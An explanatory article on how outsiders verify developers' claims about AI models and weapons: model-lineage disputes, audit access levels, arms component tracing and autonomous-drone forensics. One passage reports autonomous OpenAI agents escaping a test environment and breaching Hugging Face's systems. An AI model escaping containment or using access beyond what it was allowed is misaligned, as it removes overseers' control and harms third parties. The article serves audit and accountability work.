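# Independent technical forensics as a check on what developers say about AI systems

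## What can outsiders check about an AI system, and by what routes?

In independent technical forensics, people who neither built a system nor depend on its developer's help examine it to test claims about it. For artificial intelligence (AI), the questions range from which model a website uses to who made the chips used to train it.

In early January 2026, outside analysts compared the published weights of a Naver Cloud model (the learned numbers that determine what it does) with those of Alibaba's Qwen. They reported that the two models' image-processing components were almost the same. Naver had entered a South Korean government contest for models built from scratch, but it acknowledged adopting an outside component, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. The science ministry disqualified the company on 15 January, according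 to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

### Five kinds of claim and three routes

Naver's case was about lineage, meaning which earlier model, if any, a model descends from. Lineage is part of the broader question of identity, or which model is running. Developers also make claims about the origin of their hardware, which covers who designed and manufactured the chips. Claims about training compute concern the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, though developers usually give the number of chips and the hours they ran instead. Claims about safeguards concern measures against harmful or forbidden behaviour, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. Claims about human control concern whether a person decides, or can step in, before a system acts, and they matter most for weapons.

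Outsiders have three main ways to check what developers say about AI systems. One is a teardown, which is taking a device or chip apart to identify its components, maker and construction. For instance, analysts have opened Huawei's Ascend AI processors to learn who made the dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits.

In black-box probing, an investigator sends inputs to a system and studies its outputs without seeing inside it. On 20 August 2026, a model codenamed Ox Alpha appeared without a named maker on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many companies' models. Users tried about 300 times to make it identify itself but got no credible answer. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, traced it within three days to the GLM-5.3 line of the Chinese company Zhipu, and the official announcement on 26 August confirmed the attribution. Sometimes a slip in the product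 is enough to reveal a model's origin. Cursor confirmed that its Composer 2 coding model started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

Supply-chain tracing follows an identified item through the records of those who made, sold and shipped it. The basic tool is the trace request, a formal question to a manufacturer, supplier or government about who received the item and when. The answers can expose diversion, the movement of an item from an authorised holder to an unauthorised one.

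The routes reach different claims, and some claims only partly:

| Claim about | Teardown | Black-box probing | Supply-chain tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and lineage | Rarely | Yes, by comparison with known models | Sometimes, if a supplier kept records of use |
| Origin of hardware | Yes: who made the parts | No | Yes: who received them |
| Training compute | What one chip can do | Very little | How many chips arrived, if the records are complete |
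| Safeguards | Rarely | Yes, for the inputs tried | No |
| Human control | Which sensors, processors and radio links are present | Rarely, since outsiders can seldom query such systems | Which parts the maker bought |

Training compute and human control are hard for outsiders to check. Training takes place in a facility outsiders don't control, and the evidence left afterward is mostly indirect. Human control depends on what people did at a particular moment. Finding a processor capable of choosing a target doesn't establish that it chose one, because an operator could still have made every choice.

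### What access allows, and whose help it takes

What an investigator can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, they can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. With white-box access, they can inspect its internals, such as the weights and the activations (the intermediate values a model computes while handling an input). Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe an intermediate level, grey-box access, in which an investigator sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word. They add a separate category, outside-the-box access, which covers material about a system's development and deployment, such as source code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

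With only black-box access, an investigator can run test questions and write attacks by hand. More powerful methods, such as studying the model's internal mechanisms or retraining it slightly to bring out dormant abilities, require access to its internals. Casper and colleagues also note that an investigator working from outside cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, so when testing a claim about safeguards they cannot tell which of the two produced a refusal. Partly for such reasons, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) assigns lower evidentiary confidence to black-box conclusions.

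More access helps with some questions more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and their access to the audited model's internals. The number of queries and the auditor's size mattered more than access for estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to internals was decisive for detecting a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input in place of the real one. The audited models in both tasks were small classifiers trained by the researchers, so the results may not carry over to large commercial systems. They do fit the reasonable expectation that outputs are much more useful to an auditor when they are reported honestly than when the developer may have altered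 them.

Some developers give everyone white-box access by publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026) distinguishes these models from fully open ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. The download page for Upstage's *Solar Open 2*, a South Korean model, illustrates the difference. It lists about 12 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data, Nvidia B200 chips and 2 million hours of chip time. Anyone can download the weights and count them, but the file doesn't record the chip time or the make of the chips.

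Outsiders also can't tell from an open-weight model's downloaded file how a company deploys the model. The company may run its own copy with hidden instructions and filters around it, or run an altered version. In other cases, outsiders can query a deployed model but can't inspect its weights. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a white-box method, which needs access to a model's internals, that recognises a model's descendants even after substantial modification. It gives as its main practical limitation that suspect models are often available only through an interface.

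Outsiders' independence from the developer is partly a matter of degree, but inspection by invitation clearly depends on the developer's help. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the incident. The researchers worked through seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Such a visit can uncover facts that outsiders could not otherwise reach, but OpenAI chose what the researchers could see.

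Investigators can probe a system without that arrangement, but the developer can still close their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers decide whether third parties get access to the most advanced systems, and that this access is often limited to black-box testing. Researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

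Outsiders who investigate an AI system without the developer's help usually still rely on other parties. Component makers know whom they sold to, customers can hand over a device, and governments hold customs records and captured equipment. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the general point that no single actor has complete visibility into a complex AI system.

A model's supplier may have evidence that no one else can see, as in a dispute from September 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of feeding their users' conversations into Claude. Dellinger's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (2026) reports that the alleged traffic was more than 23 million inputs from Moonshot between May and July and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses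 Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic also accused the companies of passing Claude's answers off as their own. That would be model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one advertised. Users would have struggled to notice, but Anthropic had its own traffic records. Because Anthropic competes with both companies, those records need independent scrutiny. China's internet regulator is reportedly investigating.

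### How much a finding counts

A finding is evidence against a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. If it is fifty times as likely when the claim is false, the evidence is strong, but if it is about equally likely either way, it is not evidence, however striking it looks.

On 1 January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, another South Korean company, publicly accused Upstage of deriving an earlier model, Solar Open 100B, from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. The accusation rested on a cosine similarity of 0.99 between certain scaling values in the two models. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 1 is a perfect match. But these scaling values are nearly all positive and cluster around a common level, so almost any two lists of them will score close to 1.

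Sionic AI, the accuser's own company, ran the missing comparison with an unrelated model in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Microsoft's Phi, which is unrelated to Solar or GLM, also scored about 0.99 against both. When Sionic subtracted each list's average, leaving only the pattern of ups and downs, the Solar–GLM correlation fell to about 0.01. A model that does descend from GLM scored about 1.0 on the same measure.

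By then the accuser had apologised, as Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported. The recalculation could be done with public files alone, but it only removed the evidence of copying. Checking Upstage's claim that it had trained the model from scratch relied on the company's help. Digital Today reported that Upstage had opened its training logs and checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model) to about 70 officials and industry people to support the claim.

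The Naver finding at first looked similar. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) gives a cosine similarity of 99.51%. But the analysts also reported a high correlation after subtracting the means, and Naver then admitted using the Chinese technology.

Sionic AI's first result was a false positive, a result that reports a match or violation where there is none. Even a test that seldom produces them can mislead when true cases are rare. In an invented example, a test flags 95% of models derived from a certain parent and 2% of other models. An investigator uses it on 100 suspects, 5 of which are derived from that parent. On average, the test flags 4.75 of those 5 and 1.9 of the other 95. About 71% of the flagged models (4.75 of 6.65) are therefore true matches. If only one of the 100 suspects were derived from that parent, the share would drop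 to about 32%.

At large scale, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false matches than correct ones. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) revisits an example about software that sorts web pages by language. Over 100 billion documents, a false-positive rate of 0.01% yields 10 million false matches for a rare language, compared with fewer than 10,000 correct ones.

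The calculation also requires a known false-positive rate, and rates measured in the laboratory tend to be too low. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text whose users had set its threshold to give 1% false positives on benchmark texts. On real web pages from before such text was common, the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. In the invented example, if the false-positive rate were actually 10% instead of 2%, only a third of the flagged models would be real matches.

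The absence of false positives in a small sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), researchers tried their lineage test on three unrelated models with 100 queries each and found no false positives. They rightly did not claim that the false positive rate was zero, because no errors in 100 independent trials is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of nearly 3%.

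False matches between models often arise when independent developers train on similar data or for the same specialised task, according to *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). Investigators can require stronger evidence to declare a match, but they will then miss more true descendants unless they also collect more data. How much evidence to require depends on the harm an error would do. *Stemma* (2026), which presents another lineage test, reports performance at a 1% false-positive rate because a wrong accusation can do serious legal and reputational damage.

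### Refuting is easier than proving

Many developers' claims allow no exceptions, such as that every part of a model is original, that a filter always blocks certain requests, or that no chip came from a forbidden supplier. One sound counterexample refutes such a claim. Naver's image component would have broken the rule even if Naver had built its language model entirely itself.

Passing any number of tests doesn't prove a developer's claim. An investigator might compare a model with fifty published ones and find no relation, but its parent could be a fifty-first, or a model that nobody has published. Finlayson observes that without the alleged parent there is no reference to compare against. Tests of safeguards have a similar limit. If a filter fails on one input in 10,000, a thousand randomly chosen tests would all pass about 90% of the time, while a million users would run into the failure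 regularly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) likewise says that sampling in black-box tests cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs.

A counterexample refutes a developer's claim only if it survives checking, which Sionic AI's did not, and only if the claim is general. A claim that a filter stops 99% of attacks already allows for some failures, so only an estimate of the rate can contradict it. The claim must also be worded precisely enough to test. Naver's (2025) announcement of 29 December 2025 described an architecture "refined from the basics", which is too vague for any measurement to contradict. The company later argued that contestants did not have to develop the encoder, or image component, independently. The comparison was decisive when judged against the ministry's rule, which required training from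 newly initialised weights.

Passed tests are still useful evidence when the outsider has chosen a wide and unpredictable range of them, because they put an upper bound on how often the system fails on similar inputs. That bound doesn't apply to other kinds of input. It also doesn't hold if the developer knew the tests beforehand because, as Casper and colleagues warn, a developer can then correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

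## How do weapons investigators trace equipment whose maker will not help?

Russian missile factories and Iranian drone makers don't tell foreign investigators where their parts come from, but the companies whose chips and voltage converters turn up in the wreckage sometimes do. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation founded in 2011, documents weapons in war zones and traces them through the firms and governments that handled them or their components. Its database, iTrace, covers more than a million weapons, rounds of ammunition and related items, according to the Council of the European Union's *iTrace Global Reporting Mechanism on Conventional Arms and Their Ammunition* (2026), a planning document for EU funding of the work.

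### From wreckage to trace request

CAR's investigators need physical access to the weapons, so they work alongside local security forces and inspect what those forces have captured, found in a cache or collected after an attack. A party to the conflict therefore often decides what they see. In 2026 CAR published an analysis of missile and drone parts seized in 2025 from ships bound for the Houthis in Yemen. The Yemeni National Resistance Forces, who oppose the Houthis, led the seizures, according to The National's *Houthis expanding weapons cache with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026). In Ukraine, CAR has worked with the national authorities since 2018. CAR and Hayes (2025) caution in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* that CAR's teams reach only a portion of the material recovered there. CAR's percentages therefore describe the parts available for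 inspection, not Russia's whole arsenal.

Investigators from Conflict Armament Research (CAR) photograph every item and record the date and place of the inspection. CAR doesn't base investigations on pictures from social media, because their origin is often hard to verify. The inspection may take place some time after the weapon landed, and in a different place. For instance, a North Korean missile struck the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024, and CAR examined its electronics on 27 January and 1 February. The evidence therefore also depends on how well the Ukrainians looked after the debris in the weeks before CAR examined it.

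Next, investigators read the marks on the equipment. A serial number identifies a single object, a lot number identifies its batch, and a date code shows when it was made. Investigators also try to recover marks that were filed off or damaged by an explosion.

Investigators can identify a weapon by comparing it with earlier finds, before any company has replied. FlightGlobal reported that Conflict Armament Research (CAR) attributed drones in Ukraine to Iran by matching six physical features, including the cabling, labels and gyroscopes, to drones it had documented in the Middle East between 2017 and 2022. For the Kharkiv missile, investigators had the rocket motor and the tail section. CAR's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* attributes the missile to North Korea based on four characteristics, and CAR also compared it with the Iskander, a similar Russian missile. Such comparisons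 need a reference collection, just as testing whether one AI model was derived from another needs the alleged parent model.

CAR sends a trace request to follow a part back through its sellers. Damien Spleeters of CAR explained the procedure in a briefing covered by the trade publication WTTL. The request contains markings, photographs and contextual information. CAR sends requests about export-controlled items first to a government's mission to the United Nations in New York, and requests about uncontrolled parts to the manufacturer or exporter.

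The recipient has 28 days to respond, during which CAR publishes nothing about the item. If the recipient answers, CAR summarizes the answer and gives the respondent another 28 days to propose corrections. CAR can reject a government's correction, but it must then mention the objection. When an answer names the next holder, CAR writes to that holder and the procedure starts again. If four successive holders each take the full 28 days to answer, the process takes 112 days, not counting the corrections.

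Nobody has to reply, and when a state doesn't, CAR's rule is to write that it cannot say whether the transfer was legal. That seems right, since silence can come from a cautious legal department as easily as from a guilty exporter.

CAR gives up some openness to get answers. Spleeters said some companies share information but don't want CAR to name their distributors publicly. In its published photographs, CAR also hides the digits that would identify individual items. An outsider therefore can't rerun one of its traces the way anyone could rerun the comparison of Naver's weights with Qwen's. Readers have to rely on CAR's internal checks, including a five-stage verification before it releases a case on iTrace.

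Records of earlier finds also let investigators connect weapons found years apart. In 2023 CAR documented a Japanese component in the wreckage of a Shahed 136, an Iranian one-way attack drone, in Ukraine. UN experts had seen the same model of component in drones used to attack Saudi Arabia in 2019. With help from the component's manufacturer, but none from the drone's maker, CAR established that the components came from one production batch, which went to a Hong Kong company in 2017 with a Chinese electronics firm as the purported end user.

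### How often anyone answers

Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* reports that from 2015 to 2019 the organization issued 3,087 trace requests, 1,933 of them to governments, and received 1,238 formal responses, a rate of 40%. Response rates varied widely, with seven European states answering more than 95% of the time.

CAR sorts the responses into three classes. An expansive response gives everything CAR requested, or more. A permissive response gives a basis for further investigation, and a dissuasive one does not. Most responses were permissive, and 26% of those led to a request to someone further along the chain. So the 40% is not the share of cases that CAR solved.

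In 30% of attempted traces, CAR couldn't get the records because the holder had discarded them, reported that they had "expired", or no longer existed. Some of these traces may also be counted among the responses, because a company that writes back to report a missing file has still responded.

Part of the problem is that guns outlast the periods for which countries must keep records. The International Tracing Instrument, a UN agreement on marking and tracing small arms, sets a minimum of 30 years for manufacturing records and 20 years for all others. The Arms Trade Treaty requires only 10. If a country exported a rifle in 1990 and investigators recovered it in 2015, the minimum period for keeping the export record would have ended five years earlier under the Instrument and fifteen years earlier under the treaty.

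Of 2,578 recovered weapons whose date of manufacture CAR could establish, 71% were past the 20-year limit and 64% were past the 30-year limit. The 71% may overstate the loss somewhat, because a country can export a weapon long after making it. The limits are also only minimums. According to the Council's document, nothing in the agreements stops governments from sharing older records that still exist.

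Electronic parts from current wars are usually recent enough for their records to survive, but the parts themselves are harder to tell apart. In January 2025 CAR asked an EU-based company about a signal relay from a North Korean missile. The company said it mass-produces such components without serial numbers, sells them through many distributors, and can't track later sales, including those online.

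Newer evidence on whether manufacturers reply is patchy. Between February 2022 and April 2025, CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 trace requests about items in weapons recovered in Ukraine, but CAR and Hayes give no response rate alongside that number. Defense One (2024) quotes *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which found that responses from Intel, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices had been "delayed, nonresponsive, or nonexistent".

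The chip company AMD described a better record. Its compliance chief testified that it had received dozens of requests and answered all of them except where someone had covered or scratched out the chip's identifying marks (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre sent questions, not trace requests, to 224 companies that a report had linked to components in Russian equipment, and got 54 responses (24%). The 40% figure from 2015 to 2019 is a poor guide to how chip companies behave now, because most of the requests behind it went to governments.

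A low response rate matters less when one weapon contains parts from many companies. The Kharkiv missile had components linked to 26 companies. If each had a one in ten chance of sending a useful answer, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one would be about 94%. Traces across hundreds of component supply chains have also led CAR to only a handful of large distributors, so one manufacturer's reply can help explain how another's parts arrived.

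### What the marks can establish

The marks on a weapon can give a false origin. CAR reports that about 2% of the weapons it traces are counterfeit, with a much higher share in West Africa and Afghanistan. When CAR sent the Turkish gunmaker Girsan photographs of two pistols bearing the company's name, Girsan confirmed that it had made one and that the other was an unlicensed copy.

Some of the electronic components in Ukraine were also counterfeit, which CAR confirmed with the brands. Even a genuine chip may carry the brand of a company that only designed it, while a factory in another country made it. CAR therefore tends to write that a part "bears the marks" of a company, and it also uses the trace request to check whether the marks are real.

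Several findings by Conflict Armament Research (CAR) rest on dates. A weapon must have been assembled after its newest part was made and before it was used. *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) applies this to the Kharkiv missile. Investigators counted more than 290 foreign electronic components of 50 models. Half carried readable date codes, and more than three quarters of those codes fell between 2021 and 2023. CAR concluded that the missile was assembled no earlier than March 2023, which means it was assembled, transferred to Russia and used within about ten months. The dates also show that North Korea had recent access to foreign electronics, although UN sanctions have prohibited its missile production since 2006.

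The interval was shorter for a Shahed that Ukrainian forces recovered on 22 April 2023. Conflict Armament Research's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023) describes a part inside the drone that converts one direct-current voltage to another. A company in China had marked the part as made between 9 and 15 January that year. That left at most 103 days for the part to reach the drone's assemblers and for the finished drone to reach eastern Ukraine.

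Conflict Armament Research (CAR) dates Russia's Kh-101 cruise missiles from a 13-digit production code on the missile. CAR's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022) covers two that struck Kyiv on 23 November 2022. The code on one indicated production in October or November, so it was at most 53 days old when Russia fired it. The code on the other indicated July to September, so it could have been nearly five months old. In an update a year later, CAR examined seven more and found that Russia had used three within two months of production and another three within three months.

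CAR inferred how to read the code and mentions no confirmation from the manufacturer. A wrong reading would eventually date a missile's production after its impact, and none of the reported dates does. But Russia appears to have tried to hide such information. Kyiv Post, relaying the journal Defense Express, reported that the Russians ground off serial numbers from early 2023 and later switched to digits that looked random. The same article still dated a new missile to the last quarter of 2023 from a photograph of its remains.

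CAR could still date the missile that hit Kyiv's Okhmatdyt children's hospital in July 2024. Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile used to strike Kyiv children's hospital was produced recently* reports CAR's estimate that the missile was made at most three months before the attack, and possibly only eight days before. The range is wide, apparently because the missile's code gives only the quarter of the year. Investigators had only part of the missile's number, but its format matched the markings on 11 other Kh-101s, according to Militarnyi's *CAR Report*.

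Marks were less helpful when Russia began building its own version of the Shahed. In July 2023 CAR examined two drones called Geran-2, a name Russia had already put on drones from Iran. The Kyiv Independent reported that the components bore the brands of 22 companies in seven countries, but those brands did little to show where the drones had been assembled.

CAR attributed the two drones to Russia because the airframe and internal units, including navigation, differed greatly from the Iranian ones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has likely started producing its domestic version of Shahed drones*. *Russia Is Replicating Iranian Drones and Using Them to Attack Ukraine* (Ismay, 2023) adds that some electronic modules matched those in other Russian drones. Later evidence supports the attribution. CAR and Hayes cite an outside estimate that Russia produced at least 4,700 such drones at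 one site between January and August 2024.

With enough dated parts, investigators can also see a supply chain change. In a Kh-69 cruise missile from August 2024, 29% of the components made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023 and 94% in 2024. This suggests that Russia had replaced many foreign parts, at least in this type of missile. But the evidence comes from a single missile, and nearly all the identifiable parts in a sample of 20 Shahed-type drones were still foreign.

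Conflict Armament Research (CAR) used labels as well as dates in its 2026 work on the Houthi shipments. *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 parts from seizures in 2024 and 2025. According to the Jerusalem Post, CAR analysed how suppliers had labelled components and linked those from one seizure to at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten missile types.

A trace can show where a part came from, and sometimes who bought it, but not what the finished system does. For example, a trace of one of the Nvidia computing modules found in Russian drones might lead to a distributor, but it wouldn't show what software the module ran. A trace also doesn't show that the part's maker did anything wrong. CAR found no evidence that the branded manufacturers had shipped missile or drone components directly to Russia after the 2022 invasion, or to Iran or North Korea.

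### AI hardware and model files

When a weapon's maker will not help, investigators turn to the companies that made its components. This works when the components carry distinguishing marks and somebody has kept the sales records. AI hardware meets these conditions fairly well. Processors for large AI systems are expensive and come from a few companies, which normally put serial numbers on the boards and servers they sell. Most of the equipment is recent, so the records should still exist.

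A chip company's suppliers can also provide answers when the company won't. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, linked a die from a Huawei processor to an order from a different customer, Sophgo. Investigators would still face CAR's usual difficulties, since a manufacturer knows its first buyer but may not know the third, and someone can scratch off a serial number.

AI processors are harder for investigators to get hold of than missile wreckage, which ends up with the country under attack, because the processors stay in buildings that their owner controls. A developer can also rent processors in another country without taking delivery of any. Even a complete trace of the hardware would then lead only to the data centre's owner, and investigators would need the owner's records to learn whose model the processors had trained.

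A copied model file meets none of the conditions by default. It has no unique mark, because a digital copy is identical to the original, including any name or number inside it. Investigators can compute a hash, a short string derived from a file's contents, and matching hashes show that two files are the same. But every exact copy has the same hash, so investigators can't use it to tell the copy that a company bought from the one that someone stole. Changing a single weight also produces a different hash, so the hash no longer links the altered file to the original.

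Copying a model's weights also requires no shipment, customs form or distributor, and the owner may not notice because they still have the original. A website that hosts an open-weight model may log downloads, but the log covers only the first recipient, who can pass the file on. Weights have no component makers in the usual sense, and the company that sold the processors has no record of where the weights went after training. Using a model through an interface does leave traffic records, as in Anthropic's dispute with Moonshot and DeepSeek, but the supplier holds them.

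A developer could create the missing conditions by making a tiny, harmless change to each customer's copy and keeping a list of who received which version. If one copy leaked and the change survived, the developer could look up the first recipient, much as a gunmaker looks up a serial number. This would help the developer trace a leak much more than it would help an outsider check the developer's claims, because the developer would control both the marks and the list.

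## Can wreckage show that a weapon chose its own target?

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on that country, described attacks by a drone called the Kargu-2. Several news outlets suggested these were the first attacks in which machines had hunted people on their own. The Turkish company STM built the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that dives into its target. Tracing the drone's parts, as Conflict Armament Research does, could not settle who or what chose its targets.

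The attacks took place in 2020, when forces backing Libya's UN-recognised government drove back troops led by Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

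This wording is less definite than the headlines were. The "or" leaves open which weapon carried out which attack, and a drone that can attack without a connection to its operator may still have had one. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an analysis by James Vincent of The Verge, who noted that the Panel never stated outright that an unsupervised machine had killed anyone. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Vincent that the Panel's paragraph "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. But Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies, thought the drone could work autonomously but that outsiders did not necessarily know whether it had. He added that missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which made it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

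The Panel listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons Turkey had sent to Libya in breach of the embargo. For its account of the fighting, it cited confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary. Readers can't check the confidential sources, and a think-tank paper or social media post is unlikely to reveal whether a drone was connected to its operator when it attacked. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in the AI Incident Database, observed that the Panel had not specified how independently the drone acted or how closely people oversaw it.

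STM denied that its drone had attacked targets autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Ismael Demir, Turkey's president of defence industries, also denied it but acknowledged that Turkish weapons could use the technology, as Kallenborn (2025) recounts in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*. STM's own marketing had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for attacking vehicles and people. The advertisement and the denial are both weak evidence, because a manufacturer has a commercial reason to exaggerate what its weapon can do and may later play it down for legal reasons. Turkey was also one of three countries that either did not answer the Panel's questions about arms supplies or answered without detail.

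Better evidence might not have settled the matter, because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), set out two possibilities. If the Kargu-2 could carry out every step of an attack and distinguish between many kinds of target, most definitions would cover it. If it merely locked onto moving objects and followed them with its camera, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile. People watching from the ground could not have told the two apart.

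### What examiners can look for after an attack

Arms inspectors usually look for weapons production. Enriching uranium for a bomb, for example, takes rows of centrifuges, which are large and have few other uses. Kallenborn argues that this approach works poorly for autonomous weapons, because autonomy is mostly software and may be just a setting on a drone that a person can also fly. Building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have made paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves. He proposes that investigators focus on examining weapons during and after use. The war in Ukraine provides many drones to examine, since each side has built and fielded more than a million and loses them constantly.

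One of his indicators is whether the drone has a means of receiving commands. If a recovered drone seems to have none, he considers that strong evidence that it operated autonomously. But a drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch doesn't need commands either, so the finding has to be combined with evidence about how the target was chosen.

A weapon's behaviour in flight can also help show whether it chose its own target. Sensors near a battlefield might record it responding faster than any person could. Hundreds of drones attacking together would also be hard for individual pilots to control, but drones programmed with set routes would look much the same. Kallenborn therefore gives more weight to signs that a large group adapted to events as they happened. Both indicators can be checked without wreckage, but only if somebody recorded the attack.

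The most direct evidence is any data that survives on board, such as flight logs, altitude readings, images and video. But military drones may encrypt this data or destroy themselves, and investigators seldom have a known copy of the drone's software for comparison, as they might with a commercial model. Kallenborn expects forensic examination to supply clues that investigators then weigh alongside intercepted orders, military doctrine and official policy.

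His remaining indicator is whether the weapon contains a chip designed for AI. He treats the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that the weapon lacks autonomous capabilities, but its presence as inconclusive.

A drone needs a capable processor to choose a target from camera images, so a drone without one cannot have picked out a fuel tank by sight. But finding such a processor in the wreckage doesn't prove that the drone chose its target, because it may have used the processor to follow landmarks or to keep tracking a target that a pilot had already selected.

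Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of self-targeting drones and 60% of piloted ones carry an AI chip. Finding a chip is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the drone is self-targeting as if it is piloted, while finding no chip is eight times as likely if it is piloted (40% against 5%).

This advantage shrinks if targeting software can run on ordinary processors. Mittelsteadt (2021) cautions in *AI Verification* that these may be enough for small drones. If 30% of the self-targeting drones in the example managed without an AI chip, finding no AI chip would be only about 1.3 times as likely in a piloted drone as in a self-targeting one (40% against 30%). To rule out self-targeting, examiners therefore have to show that no processor on board could run the targeting software, which takes more work than noting that an AI chip is missing.

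### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small fixed-wing Russian drone called a Molniya approached a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage believe people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and its software then chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks.

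The examiners studied this wreck and those of other Molniya drones that had struck the city. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

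Ukrainian officials said the computer's storage was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that let the drone follow landmarks and stay on course. They also said they had examined code showing which types of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

These findings support different conclusions, and most of them have other possible explanations:

| Reported finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
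|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody was steering the drones by radio | They may have flown to fixed coordinates, or a pilot may have used a fibre-optic cable |
| A camera and a Jetson Orin | The drone could analyse images in flight | The computer may only have helped with navigation |
| Stored images of terrain | The drone could navigate by landmarks | Who or what chose the target |
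| Code showing types of target | The software could recognise and attack certain objects | Whether it did so on this flight |

According to Kramer, air defence commanders first suspected that the drones were autonomous because they carried Nvidia modules and had no antennas, and further investigation confirmed it. The list of objects to attack in the drones' code is the strongest evidence, because a drone that only flew to coordinates would not need one. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. That seems to overstate the module's value as evidence, since drones with human pilots carry similar ones.

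Even the code shows only what the software could do, but what it did on 6 July remains an inference. The drone missed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes it failing to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploding near people sheltering below. The point of impact therefore doesn't show what the drone was aiming at, or whether it had selected a target by then. A timestamped log of what the software detected during the flight could settle this, but the officials mentioned only maps and code.

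The answer also depends on what "chose its own target" means. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at Ukraine's Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". According to the Ukrainian account, people chose the petrol station and the types of object, while software chose the individual object. Someone who considers the petrol station the target could fairly say that a human selected it. UNIDIR had raised the same difficulty about Libya, where the operators' programming of the drones was itself a form of human control. More wreckage wouldn't resolve that disagreement, but stating exactly which choice the machine is supposed to have made does help.

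#### Who examined the evidence

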